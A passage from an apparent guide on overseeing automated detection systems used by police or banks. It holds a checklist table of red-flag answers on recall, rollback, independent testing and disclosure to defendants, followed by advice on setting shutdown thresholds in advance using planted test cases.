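| How would anyone notice a fall in recall? | Regular samples or planted cases, with a named person responsible | "We would see fewer alerts" |
| Can the operator undo an attack? | Staff have practised returning to an earlier model and tracing its decisions | No old models, or no logs |
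| Can independent testers examine it? | Yes, under the contract | The vendor forbids it |
| Will a defendant learn that it was used? | Yes, from the case file | Staff have instructions to leave it out of reports |

An answer of "We don't know" should also stop deployment if the operator could reasonably have found out. Even one answer from the last column rules out using the system for arrests, searches or frozen accounts. The operator might still use it to decide the order in which staff read cases, as long as staff read every case and take no action because of a score.

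The operator should also decide before launch when to switch the system off, since staff will find that decision harder once they depend on the system. For example, a bank could suspend its model if it catches fewer than 70% of 200 planted cases. A model that catches 80% of such cases on average would fail that test by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts, while one whose average had dropped to 60% would almost always fail. The bank should repeat the test after every major update and add any disguises that investigators have found since the previous test.
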